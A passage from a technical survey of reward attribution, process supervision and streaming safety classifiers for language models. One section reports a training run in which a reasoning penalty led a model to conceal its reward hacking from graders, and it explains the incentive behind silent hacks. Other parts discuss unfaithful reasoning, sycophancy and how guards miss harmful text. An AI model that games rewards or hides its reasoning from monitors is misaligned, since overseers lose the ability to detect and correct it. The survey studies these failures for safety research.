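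The second experiment used all three error types to train a small model, T5-large, to answer questions from supplied passages. Annotators compared its answers with those of a model trained on ordinary preferences. They found the fine-grained model's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. For overall quality, they preferred the fine-grained model in 30.5% of cases and the other model in 24.5%, or 61 against 49 of the 200 questions, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The factual-error reward model classified 81.6% of the fine-grained model's sentences as free of errors, compared with 78.1% after preference training and 74.9% before either kind of training.

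This comparison changed the location of the reward and also replaced one general reward model with three narrowly defined ones. The completeness model picked the right answer from a pair 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the preference model, which judged overall quality. Some of the improvement probably came from asking annotators clearer questions.

### Dividing an existing score

Marking errors took workers about six minutes per question, no longer than comparing answers. But a developer who already has a reward model for whole responses would need new annotations, so later researchers have looked for ways to get token rewards from the existing model.

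Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, score every prefix of the response and reward each token by the change:

r_t = R(x, y₁…y_t) − R(x, y₁…y_{t−1})

Suppose the reward model gives 0.1 to the prompt alone, then 0.3, 0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 as the model adds four tokens. The token rewards are 0.2, 0.1, −1.2 and 0.1. When they are added up, each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

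Σ r_t = R(x, y) − R(x, no response) = −0.7 − 0.1 = −0.8

The prompt's own score is the same for every response to that prompt, so subtracting it does not change which response is best. A more serious concern is that developers train reward models on finished responses, so the scores for unfinished ones may be unreliable.

Li and colleagues added these rewards to PPO and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers to general questions with the answers it gave before reinforcement learning. LLaMA-7B won 33.5% of comparisons and lost 31.5% after ordinary PPO, but won 59.5% and lost 20.5% with token rewards. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, wins and losses both rose by 5 to 7 percentage points, so the net benefit was little or none, although the reward model's scores improved for all three models. In tests of harmlessness, the share of safe responses rose by 0.1 to 7 points in four of five comparisons and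 fell by 7 points in the fifth.

Attention weights take even less work to obtain. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives token t the reward α_t × R(x, y), where α_t is the token's share of the reward model's attention when the model computes the final score. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so a good sentence that attracts attention gets a large penalty when the response's score is negative. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

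They also tried spreading the score evenly over all tokens, which adds no information about which ones mattered. The average rewards during training were:

| Task | One score at the end | Spread evenly | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

An automated judge preferred the attention-trained dialogue model to the ordinary one 69% of the time. But spreading the reward evenly across tokens achieved 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain in dialogue reward, so most of that gain may have come from giving rewards earlier rather than to the right tokens. On film reviews, though, only attention weights helped. The method has also been hard to reproduce. When Li and colleagues tried it with PPO on general questions and summaries, reward scores were lower than with ordinary PPO every time.

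*SCAR* (2025) instead divides the score among segments of text by their Shapley values, because attention may not reflect what determined the score.

All three methods keep the total reward the same, apart from the prompt's score. In theory, a model that maximized the total would therefore behave as it would under a single score. Redistribution can speed up or steady training, but it can't correct a reward model that is wrong. If the reward model gives flattering responses higher scores, redistribution may assign the extra reward to the flattering parts.

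### Using the reward model's gradients

Two methods from 2026 estimate each token's effect from the reward model's gradients, which show how its score would respond to small changes in the input. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start from a model that scores each step of a solution. Their method, Process-to-Token, estimates how much a step's score would change if a meaningless padding token replaced one of its tokens:

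influence of token i ≈ ∇R · (e_i − e_null)

Here e_i and e_null are the vectors that represent the token and the padding in the reward model, and ∇R is the gradient of the score with respect to e_i. One backward pass through the model gives the influence of every token. Each token then receives the step's reward plus a share of a bonus or penalty:

reward of token i = R_step × (1 + 0.5 × |influence of i| / Σ |influence|)

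Because the formula ignores the sign of the influence, it can penalize the wrong token. Suppose a step scores −1 and its three tokens have influences of −0.6, +0.4 and 0. Their rewards are −1.3, −1.2 and −1, so the token that improved the step gets a larger penalty than the neutral one. A version that used the sign still did slightly worse, perhaps because the positive and negative adjustments within a step did not balance.

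When Wu, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on whether its final answers were correct, it averaged 48.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks. Adding the step scores raised this to 50.6%, and dividing them among tokens raised it to 53.8%. Only the last 3.2 points can be credited to token-level division, because the step scores add new information. This gain is surprisingly large, since the division changes the average token's reward by just 1% in a 50-token step. It depends on which token is treated as meaningless. When the end-of-reply marker was used instead of padding, accuracy was 50.3%, no better than with undivided step scores.

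Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, modify GRPO, an algorithm that needs no value model. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and gives every token in a response the same weight, A, which is positive if the response scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Their method, DATC, multiplies A by a separate factor for each token:

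w_t = T × softmax(A × d_t / τ)

T is the number of tokens, and d_t estimates how much the reward would rise if the model made token t more likely. The softmax turns these values into positive shares that add up to 1, and τ controls how concentrated they are. For a bad response, A is negative, so the tokens with the most negative d_t are pushed down the most.

The factors average 1, and in the main experiments none could exceed 4. If the slur in the 100-token response had a factor of 4, the factors for the other 99 tokens would average about 0.97. The slur would get about four times the usual penalty, but the other tokens would still get 96% of the total. DATC therefore gives some tokens more weight without isolating them.

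Hu and colleagues compared several methods on the same version of Qwen3-14B-Base. The scores are win rates, in percent, on two sets of open-ended requests:

| Method | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| DATC | 49.6 | 39.3 |
| DATC with shuffled factors | 32.6 | 27.0 |
| Process-to-Token | 36.4 | 29.7 |
| Prefix differences (RED) | 13.2 | 22.3 |

Shuffling keeps each response's factors but assigns them to the wrong tokens. This removed the whole gain, so the benefit of DATC must depend on which tokens it emphasizes, unlike much of the gain from attention weights in dialogue. Process-to-Token barely differed from GRPO, perhaps because the reward model in this test scored whole responses, not steps. Prefix differences did far worse here than with PPO, so the training algorithm may matter as much as the method of dividing the reward.

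DATC's advantage was smaller for models that already followed instructions well. On AlpacaEval, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B improved only from 72.8% to 73.7%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. DATC also sometimes emphasizes different tokens from those a reader would choose. When a response wrongly listed "Tap water" among the things that support wildlife in the Amazon, DATC gave "water" a high factor, though a reader might have marked "Tap".

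### How finely to divide

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue against dividing rewards as finely as possible. People usually judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and they judge this from sentences or larger units. A reward model learns from noisy comparisons of whole responses, so it has little reliable information about single tokens, and using it to assign them precise rewards can amplify its errors.

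The method first divides the score among sentences. It deletes one word at a time, with up to three deletions per sentence, and records how the score and the model's representation of the sentence change. A bargaining formula from game theory turns these measurements into shares and is meant to keep important sentences from getting too little. A small network then redistributes each sentence's share among its tokens, within fixed limits.

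Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B in several ways and had GPT-4o-mini choose between the results:

| S2T-RLHF compared with | S2T-RLHF preferred | Other method preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the response | 53.0% | 36.5% |
| Attention weights | 51.5% | 38.0% |
| Shapley values (SCAR) | 48.1% | 43.1% |
| Division among sentences only | 54.5% | 35.4% |
| Division among tokens only | 48.6% | 41.6% |

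The smaller lead over Shapley values is indirect evidence that they also improve on a single score. Shapley values were the slowest method, at 27 seconds per training step, compared with 21 for S2T-RLHF, 13 for attention weights and 12 for a single score.

In the last two rows, the sentence-only version lost by more than the token-only version, which doesn't support the claim that sentences are a better unit than tokens. The order was reversed when a reward model was the judge, with S2T-RLHF leading the sentence-only version by 5 points and the token-only version by 9. Combining the two levels worked best under both judges, but whether sentences or tokens did better on their own depended on the judge.

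The evidence on stability favours sentence-level rewards more clearly. Late in training, the token-only version had drifted furthest from the original model, the full method almost as far, and the sentence-only version much less. In one example with about three times the usual learning rate, rewards under the attention and Shapley methods fell below zero and stayed there for much of training. This did not happen with S2T-RLHF.

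If the best unit depends on the failure, token rewards should do relatively well on toxicity. Attention weights narrowly beat S2T-RLHF on two toxicity datasets, by 2 and 4 points, and lost to it on the other three datasets. However, the 4-point lead was on ToxiGen, where many hateful statements contain no slurs, so obviously toxic words are a poor explanation for that lead.

### What happens to each failure

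Most of these experiments measured general preferences, sentiment or mathematical accuracy, and few measured a specific failure. The detoxification experiment shows directly that rewarding smaller units can help reduce toxicity. For the other failures, most conclusions have to be inferred from how the methods work.

Penalties on single tokens can work even when the unwanted behaviour depends on context. When a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, a penalty on the "5" lowers its probability after that prompt, not everywhere. The reward model must first identify the answer as wrong, but it is then clear which token to penalize.

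Flattery is different because removing it may leave the more serious problem untouched. Suppose a reply opens with "What a brilliant point!" and then agrees that the sun revolves around the earth. A penalty on the opening would teach the model to leave out the compliment but still agree. Bohacek and colleagues found that flattery can rise steeply without any increase in agreement, so there is little reason to expect that reducing one would reduce the other. If the developer's measure of sycophancy mostly reflects flattery, the training would appear to have worked.

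When a response omits something, prefix differences can place the penalty only where it becomes clear that the information will not appear. Suppose an ideal reward model scores the prompt 0 and an answer about a medicine 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 after three correct sentences, then −0.4 when the answer ends without mentioning a dangerous interaction. The rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −1. The penalty falls on the token that ends the response, or on an earlier sentence if that sentence closes the topic. This discourages the model from stopping there but does not show it what to add. The model can learn what to add only if some of its sampled responses mention the interaction and receive a higher reward.

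When a response leaves out a fact, attention weights, Shapley values and Process-to-Token have to divide the penalty among the words that are present, all of which may be correct. In Process-to-Token, replacing any of those words would not restore the missing fact, so their measured influences would have little to do with the omission. The formula would still convert those influences into shares that add up to 1.

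The question-answering experiment gives some direct evidence about omissions. When Wu and colleagues removed the whole-response reward for completeness, the completeness score fell from 0.27 to 0.12 and answers became 8% shorter. Raising the weight on irrelevance from 0.2 to 0.4 cut the length by about a third and lowered the completeness score from 0.24 to −0.23. A model can avoid penalties for irrelevant text by writing less, so penalties on segments can cause omissions if nothing rewards completeness.

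When clauses are harmful only in combination, any division of the penalty between them is a convention. In the post about the empty house and its spare key, prefix differences give the whole penalty to whichever clause comes second, while Shapley values split it equally. Both divisions sum to the full penalty, and nothing about the post makes one of them right. Either could still work in training, because dropping one clause is enough to remove the harm. But dropping either statement from the car seller's misleading reply leaves the buyer just as uninformed about the accident, so the seller has to add something.

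Dividing the score can't help if the reward model lacks the information to recognize the failure, as when an honest denial and a dishonest one use the same words.

Code presents a more practical problem because a half-written function usually can't run, so tests give no prefix scores to compare. A pass-or-fail result also has no gradient. Developers could train a reward model to predict the test results, but it would have to detect that a `>` should be `>=` before it could put the penalty there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their token rewards cannot accurately credit each step of reasoning, which makes it difficult to improve coding or mathematics without specialized data. Chen and colleagues suggest that feedback on each step, or feedback from a program that checks the result, may suit such tasks better than dividing a score among sentences.

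## Process supervision

In process supervision, developers judge each step directly instead of dividing up a score for the whole response. In outcome supervision, they judge only the result. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where a step is usually one line of working and one mistake can make everything after it wrong.

### Scoring a solution step by step

An outcome reward model reads a finished solution and estimates whether the final answer is correct. A process reward model makes an estimate after every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the score for step t as

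p_t = PRM(question and steps 1 to t − 1, step t)

Training such a model requires solutions with labelled steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each line of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label was for ambiguous cases, such as a valid but unhelpful suggestion. The reward model learned to predict the label at the end of each line. The researchers scored a new solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, which worked better than using the lowest probability.

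Suppose a shirt costs $40, a shop takes 25% off and then adds 10% tax to the reduced price, and the question is what three shirts cost. With invented scores, two solutions might look like this:

| Step | Correct solution | Score | Faulty solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of 40 is 10 | 0.98 | 25% of 40 is 10 | 0.98 |
| 2 | The reduced price is 30 | 0.97 | The reduced price is 30 | 0.97 |
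| 3 | With tax of 3, it is 33 | 0.95 | With tax of 4, it is 34 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 3 × 33 = 99 | 0.96 | 3 × 34 = 102 | 0.60 |
| Product | | 0.87 | | 0.06 |
| Minimum | | 0.95 | | 0.10 |

The product and the minimum both rank the correct solution higher here, but they can disagree when solutions differ in length. Twenty steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.36, which is lower than the 0.40 of a two-step solution with scores of 1 and 0.40. The minimum ranks the longer solution far higher, at 0.95 against 0.40. The product is the better rule if each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier steps are. If the reward model instead scores every step slightly below 1 regardless of how likely it is to be right, the product penalizes solutions for being long.

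The last step of the faulty solution has no obvious label, because the multiplication is right but the number it starts from is wrong. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that correctness has no clear definition after a first mistake. Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting labels only up to the first wrong step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead labels prefixes, meaning everything up to a given step. A prefix that contains an error stays wrong however it continues, so a model trained on these labels learns to find the first error.

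### Two early comparisons

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first broad comparison of these two kinds of feedback, using school-level word problems and a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained one version by rewarding correct final answers and another by having it imitate complete human solutions. For each problem, they sampled 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. People then checked the steps of solutions that had reached the right answer.

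| Trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but models rewarded only for final answers more often reached correct ones through faulty reasoning. In one example, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total.

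These results are better evidence for imitating human solutions than for process reward models. Only the model in the last row uses a process reward model, and its rate of faulty reasoning differs from that in the row above by 0.9 percentage points, or about two of the 200 solutions that people checked for each model. The raters also often disagreed. The 12.4% in the third row would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a step wrong, and 22.8% if one was enough.

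The outcome reward model had partly learned to judge steps anyway. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels it was trained on 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more feedback, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it did so for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority vote.

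Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. The large process reward model supplied all the step labels and one set of outcome labels for the same solutions. Models trained on step labels performed better at every dataset size. The trend suggested that a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, which could explain why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference in final answers.

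Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of process supervision to easier credit assignment. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so learning that another one is wrong adds little. They deliberately favoured convincing wrong solutions when building their dataset, in which only 14.2% of solutions reached the right answer although 73.1% of the labelled steps were correct.

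These experiments used the scores to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Training on the scores adds a risk, described in *VeriGate* (2026), that the model may learn to write steps that the reward model overrates, without reasoning any better.

### Finding the first wrong step

A common test for process reward models is ProcessBench, which contains model-written solutions to mathematics problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions. The reward model has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains the scoring. If a is the accuracy on faulty solutions and b the accuracy on correct ones,

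F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model that never reports an error has a = 0 and b = 1, so it scores 0. A model that finds the right step in 60% of faulty solutions and reports no error in 90% of correct ones scores 0.72.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that early process reward models usually failed to generalize from two easier problem sets to harder problems, and that general language models prompted to criticize each step did better.

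Several newer methods try to avoid human step labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model on a language model's judgements of where the first error lies, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses only outcome labels. But large collections of step labels still seem to help. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the proposed method beat a conventional process reward model by 9.2% under the same conditions, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had much more step-level training data, scored highest overall. A model trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly.

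Some benchmarks go beyond written mathematics. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes VisualProcessBench as having 26,950 human labels on solutions to problems with images, although the evaluation leaves out steps that annotators called neutral. *GPRM* (2026) uses a benchmark where the task is to find the earliest critical error in an agent's run on a task such as web shopping.

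*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a process reward model that judges individual steps in writing tests that reveal bugs. The model was right on 77.1% of human-verified steps, compared with about 57% for always giving the more common label, a baseline inferred from the model's precision and recall. It recognized 78.6% of the good steps. If its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one step in about 62% of error-free four-step solutions. A model that judges steps fairly accurately can therefore still be unreliable on whole solutions.

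### Sound steps in a bad response

Scoring a response by its steps assumes that it is bad only if some step is bad. Let b equal 1 if step t is wrong given the text before it, and 0 otherwise. The assumption is then

h(x, y) = the largest value of b(x, steps 1 to t) over all t

This works for arithmetic, because the shirt calculation can only be wrong if one of its lines is wrong. It also works for many factual errors, since a false sentence is false even in an otherwise excellent answer. In principle it can catch contradictions too, because a judge of step 9 can see step 2 and label step 9 wrong for contradicting it.

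A model that chooses its answer before writing out its reasoning can still pass a check of every step. When Llama switched to a user's suggested answer and wrote a coherent derivation of it, the algebra contained no errors. Shen and colleagues classified 41.7% of the unfaithful reasoning in their benchmark as this kind of after-the-fact justification. Training a process reward model to check mathematics would not teach it to mark down valid steps, even ones that annotators found suspicious.

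Omissions cause a similar problem. Both statements in the car seller's misleading reply are true, so checking each for accuracy would give the reply a high score. A developer could treat the decision to stop as another step and label it wrong because the reply doesn't mention the accident. But to apply that label, someone has to judge the whole reply against what the buyer needed to know, which is effectively outcome supervision.

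A plan can also be wrong even when the work that follows is competent. Suppose a user asks whether a drug prevents deaths, and the response carefully calculates its effect on blood pressure. If the response states this plan, a labeller can mark that sentence. Uesato and colleagues covered such cases by counting a step as a major mistake if the solution could not succeed without undoing it. But some unproductive solutions contain no identifiable mistake. In an early phase of their labelling, Lightman and colleagues often got long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress. Their best scoring rule treated neutral steps as positive, so such a solution could score highly while making little progress.

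*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) offers some evidence that process supervision can make responses less consistent. A Qwen model trained only on process rewards frequently contradicted itself, and the paper suggests that the rewards encouraged reasoning that was plausible at each step but inconsistent overall. The model had only 0.5 billion parameters and wrote unusually long solutions, which may explain much of the effect.

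### What outcome labels can recover

Step labels are expensive, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much information they add. They assume that every step has a reward and that the reward R for a whole response is the sum. A developer who sees only R can still look for step rewards r whose sums match it, by minimizing

Σ (r(step 1) + … + r(step H) − R)²

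over all the responses in the data, where H is the number of steps.

For example, suppose R counts the mistakes in a response. Responses made of steps A and B have none, while those made of A and C or of B and C have one. Step C must be the mistake, even though nobody labelled it.

Jia and colleagues prove a limit on how far the fitted rewards can misjudge the average quality of a new model's responses. With probability at least 1 − δ,

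error ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of responses with outcome labels, and M is the number of candidate reward models. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio of how often the new model takes a particular step in a particular situation to how often the model that produced the data did.

It follows that outcome labels are statistically no worse than step labels, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. When solutions grow from 10 steps to 100, the formula requires 1,000 times as many responses to keep the same guarantee, although this is an upper bound and may greatly overstate the number needed in practice. The theorem also assumes that the correct reward model is among the candidates, and it does not show that ordinary training will find that model. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step labels in experiments probably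 comes from limitations of training algorithms.

For language models, the result depends heavily on what counts as the situation. If the situation is only the topic of the current sentence, similar situations recur in many responses and C can be small. But then the reward for mentioning a spare key could not depend on whether an earlier clause had mentioned that the owners were away, so the sum would not reflect the danger of mentioning both.

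If the situation instead includes all the text so far, the sum of the step rewards can represent any failure, because the whole reward can go on the last step. But that step now identifies one complete response, so C is at least the ratio between the two models' probabilities of writing that response, which can grow exponentially with length. Learning from step labels also needs good coverage, so the comparison between the two kinds of label still holds. However, it doesn't guarantee that either kind will work with a realistic amount of data, or that the fitted rewards will show where a failure is.

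### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

A reward for good-looking steps can also change what a model writes more than what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model.

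According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of training, but features associated with hacking rose by 26% in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention increased from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, those the model did not mention roughly quadrupled, while those it discussed openly fell by only about 10%. Hacking-related terms fell much more, so counting them would have made the problem seem to be shrinking. The larger fall suggests that the model also became less explicit about the hacks it did mention.

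The incentive is easy to write down. Let g be the extra reward from a shortcut and c the penalty for mentioning it:

| What the model does | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | g − c |
| Takes the shortcut silently | g |
| Does the task as intended | 0 |

A larger penalty makes hacks that the model mentions in its reasoning less rewarding, but never makes honest work better than a silent hack. In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout. The penalty therefore probably caused the change in the penalised run, though two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

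Ordinary step labels can create the same incentive without any explicit penalty for admissions. Suppose a model chooses B because a professor recommended it. If it writes this down, a labeller will probably mark the step as poor reasoning. A tidy derivation of B would get full marks, so training on these labels favours the derivation that hides the model's real reason. The failure then lies in omitting the professor's recommendation, which a reader cannot see from the text, rather than in a sentence the reader could mark.

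Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that written reasoning need not represent a model's internal reasoning, particularly where deception is possible. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), citing work by Baker and colleagues, warns that optimizing the reasoning could make it a less faithful guide to the model's decisions. Developers can also optimize the reasoning indirectly. If they use it to find and fix tasks that models can hack, then over many training runs they may end up keeping models whose reasoning does not reveal their hacks.

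Step labels are still useful when the step itself matters. A student reading a worked solution needs every line to be right, whatever process produced it. When an agent deletes a file or sends an email, the action is itself a step, so the agent can't avoid a penalty on it by not mentioning it.

Judging steps separately can remove an incentive to manipulate people. Uesato and colleagues note that an assistant trained to maximize users' total satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action by itself, higher ratings later do not reward the earlier steering. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

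### Commitment points as labels

Some developers already label steps with counterfactual rollouts, the method that researchers use to find commitment points. *MM-PRM* (2025) traces this practice to earlier work on mathematics. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) uses the percentage of continuations that reach the right answer as the training target. If V_t is the success rate after step t, the effect of that step is

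A_t = V_t − V_{t−1}

This is Duszenko's importance measure with the sign reversed. V_t corresponds to a Q-function in reinforcement learning, and A_t to an advantage. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any model can serve as step rewards without changing which behaviour is best, whereas Q-functions can give poor results.

For example, suppose half of all continuations from the prompt succeed. One response has success rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0 after its four steps, and another has 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1. Adding up the success rates gives the failed response 2.7 and the successful one 2.2. Adding up the changes in success rate instead gives −0.5 and +0.5, which ranks the successful response higher. The intermediate rates cancel out, as they did with prefix differences, leaving only the final rate minus the initial 0.5.

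Such labels need no human to judge the steps, but they take a lot of compute. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) sampled 15 solutions per question and 8 continuations from every intermediate step. With ten-step solutions, that is 1,080 continuations per question, or about 13 million for the 12,000 problems that Lightman and colleagues used. Eight continuations are also too few to locate a modest change, because at a true success rate of 50%, the estimated difference between two neighbouring steps has a standard error of 0.25. Merrill and Srivastava's deception study used 50 continuations per point and needed about 73 million in total.

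*AutoPSV* (2024) describes a substitute that takes less compute. It trains a verifier on final answers, then marks as the error the first step where the verifier's confidence falls sharply. This requires one score per step and no continuations, but the confidence may fall only after the step that introduced the error.

A commitment label also means something different from an error label. A wrong step may barely change the success rate if the model usually corrects itself, and a roughly true statement may lower it, like the remark about bacteria among the sycophantic anchors. Penalizing that remark could reduce sycophancy on the question, but it would also discourage the model from writing a sentence with nothing wrong in it.

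For hidden failures, commitment labels have one advantage over judgements of the text. They depend on what the continuations do, so a model cannot avoid the penalty just by leaving out a suspicious sentence. However, they require a reliable check of the outcome, such as the predefined actions in the deception experiments. They also cannot identify which step is responsible when the prompt already determines the outcome, because every step then gets a label of zero.

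## Classifiers that screen outputs

A trained model will still write some bad responses no matter how developers assign rewards, but a guard classifier can block some of them. The classifier doesn't have to identify which words are at fault, but what it can catch depends on when in the response it makes its decision and how much context it is given.

### When a guard decides and what it reads

A guard can check a response after every token, after every sentence, or once it is complete. Earlier checks let less harmful text reach the user, but checking more often gives the guard more chances to flag safe text. Suppose a guard wrongly flags safe text in one check out of 1,000. If the checks were independent, a guard that checked each of 500 tokens would flag 39% of safe responses, one that checked 25 sentences would flag 2.5%, and one that checked only the finished response would flag 0.1%.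 Neighbouring tokens usually get similar scores, so the real gap is smaller, but a token-level guard still needs a very low error rate per check.

The Qwen3Guard family includes full-response and token-level guards built on the same models, which allows a fairly direct comparison. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the full-response versions had F1 scores 2 to 3 points higher than the token-level versions on English responses. A developer could also run the full-response guard repeatedly as the text grows, but this is slow. If the guard processes the whole text so far after every 32 tokens, it processes about 16,900 tokens in total for a 1,024-token response.

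How much of the exchange a guard reads is separate from when it decides. The reply "Sure, here is the recipe" could be harmless or dangerous depending on the request. A guard can read the prompt and still score every token of the reply, as most of the guards below do.

### A streaming guard step by step

Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe a small open guard that they developed and tested themselves. It first reads a short safety policy and the user's prompt. Each time the protected model produces a token, the guard reads that token too and estimates

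p_t = P(unsafe | prompt, y₁…y_t)

It stops the response at the first token t where

p_t ≥ 0.975, or both p_{t−1} ≥ 0.70 and p_t ≥ 0.70

Later low scores can't reverse the decision. With invented scores, the rule works like this:

| Response | Scores of successive tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", when asked if a dangerous act is safe | 0.98 | stops at the first token |
| Advice that gradually becomes harmful | 0.10, 0.40, 0.74, 0.81 | stops at the fourth token |
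| Photography advice containing "shoot" | 0.05, 0.88, 0.12, 0.04 | continues |
| Harmful advice that leaves the guard unsure | 0.60, 0.66, 0.68, 0.65 | continues |

The high threshold catches very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches harm that becomes clear over several tokens. Qwen3Guard's streaming version always requires two flagged tokens in a row, so it can't stop a one-token answer. The multilingual version of HaloGuard requires three. Lenin and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks would hardly reveal this weakness, because they contain few responses this short.

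A rule of this kind resembles maximum pooling, but it can still catch harm that depends on a combination of details, as long as the guard's score reflects all the text so far. In the post about the empty house, the score should be low after the clause about the owners' absence and rise sharply when the spare key is mentioned.

Stopping a response does not undo what the user has already seen, so Lenin and colleagues suggest holding back a short buffer of text for the most severe harms. The stop also has to take effect immediately. In an early test at Anthropic, a software fault let through up to 128 more tokens after the guard had flagged a response (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*).

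### Where the token labels come from

To train such a guard, developers need to know where each harmful response becomes harmful, but most safety datasets label only the whole response. The Qwen team located this position, the onset, in two steps. They cut off each harmful response after every token and had several language models continue it. If a full-response guard rated at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial, the position became a candidate. A second model then judged the text up to that point without predicting what would follow. The onset is the first position that passes both tests.

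The first step is to look for a commitment point, and the second is to check whether harm has already happened. The Qwen team added the second step because language models sometimes continue harmless text in a harmful way, in which case the first step alone would place the onset too early.

For part of their training data, Lenin and colleagues generated a safe opening and a harmful continuation separately, then joined them. They knew the exact position of the join, so they didn't have to search for where the harm began. This works only for synthetic responses, and the harm may begin less abruptly in real ones.

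Two other methods don't require labels for where the harm begins. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict the full response's label from every prefix, so its score estimates how likely the full response is to be harmful. If 30% of the training responses with a certain opening are harmful, the best score after that opening is 0.3, even if the opening is innocuous. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, assume that harmful responses start out benign. They label the first ten tokens of these responses safe and the last ten unsafe, and penalize scores that fall or fluctuate in between.

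For a 30-token response that becomes harmful at the 16th token, the labels would be:

| Method | Tokens 1–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact onset | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Full-response label | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| *Kelp* | safe | no label | no label | unsafe |

The choice of labels matters a lot when a single flagged token can end a response. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the same guard in two ways. One version copied the response's label to every token. The other gradually replaced those labels with estimates based on where the guard's own score had risen in the previous round of training. The copied labels led to 137 false alarms and 10 missed responses, and the refined labels to 38 false alarms and 31 misses. The refined labels raised F1 by 6 points when any token could trigger a stop, but by only 1 point when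 the guard was judged on its score at the final token. Copied labels therefore barely worsened the guard's final verdicts, but they made it flag safe text too early.

People also find it hard to mark exactly where a response becomes unsafe. The Qwen team reports low agreement on individual tokens, so their annotators marked the first unsafe sentence instead. On 813 responses, the streaming guard's first flag fell in the marked sentence 86% of the time. This is encouraging, but the researchers had already removed the responses on which annotators disagreed. A guard that flagged every response immediately would also do well if most of the remaining responses were harmful from the first sentence.

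### Judging the prompt instead of the reply

Lenin and colleagues found that their first guard had learned to judge replies largely from the prompt. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses in their first synthetic corpus had any safe text before the harm, so a guard could predict most labels while hardly reading the reply.

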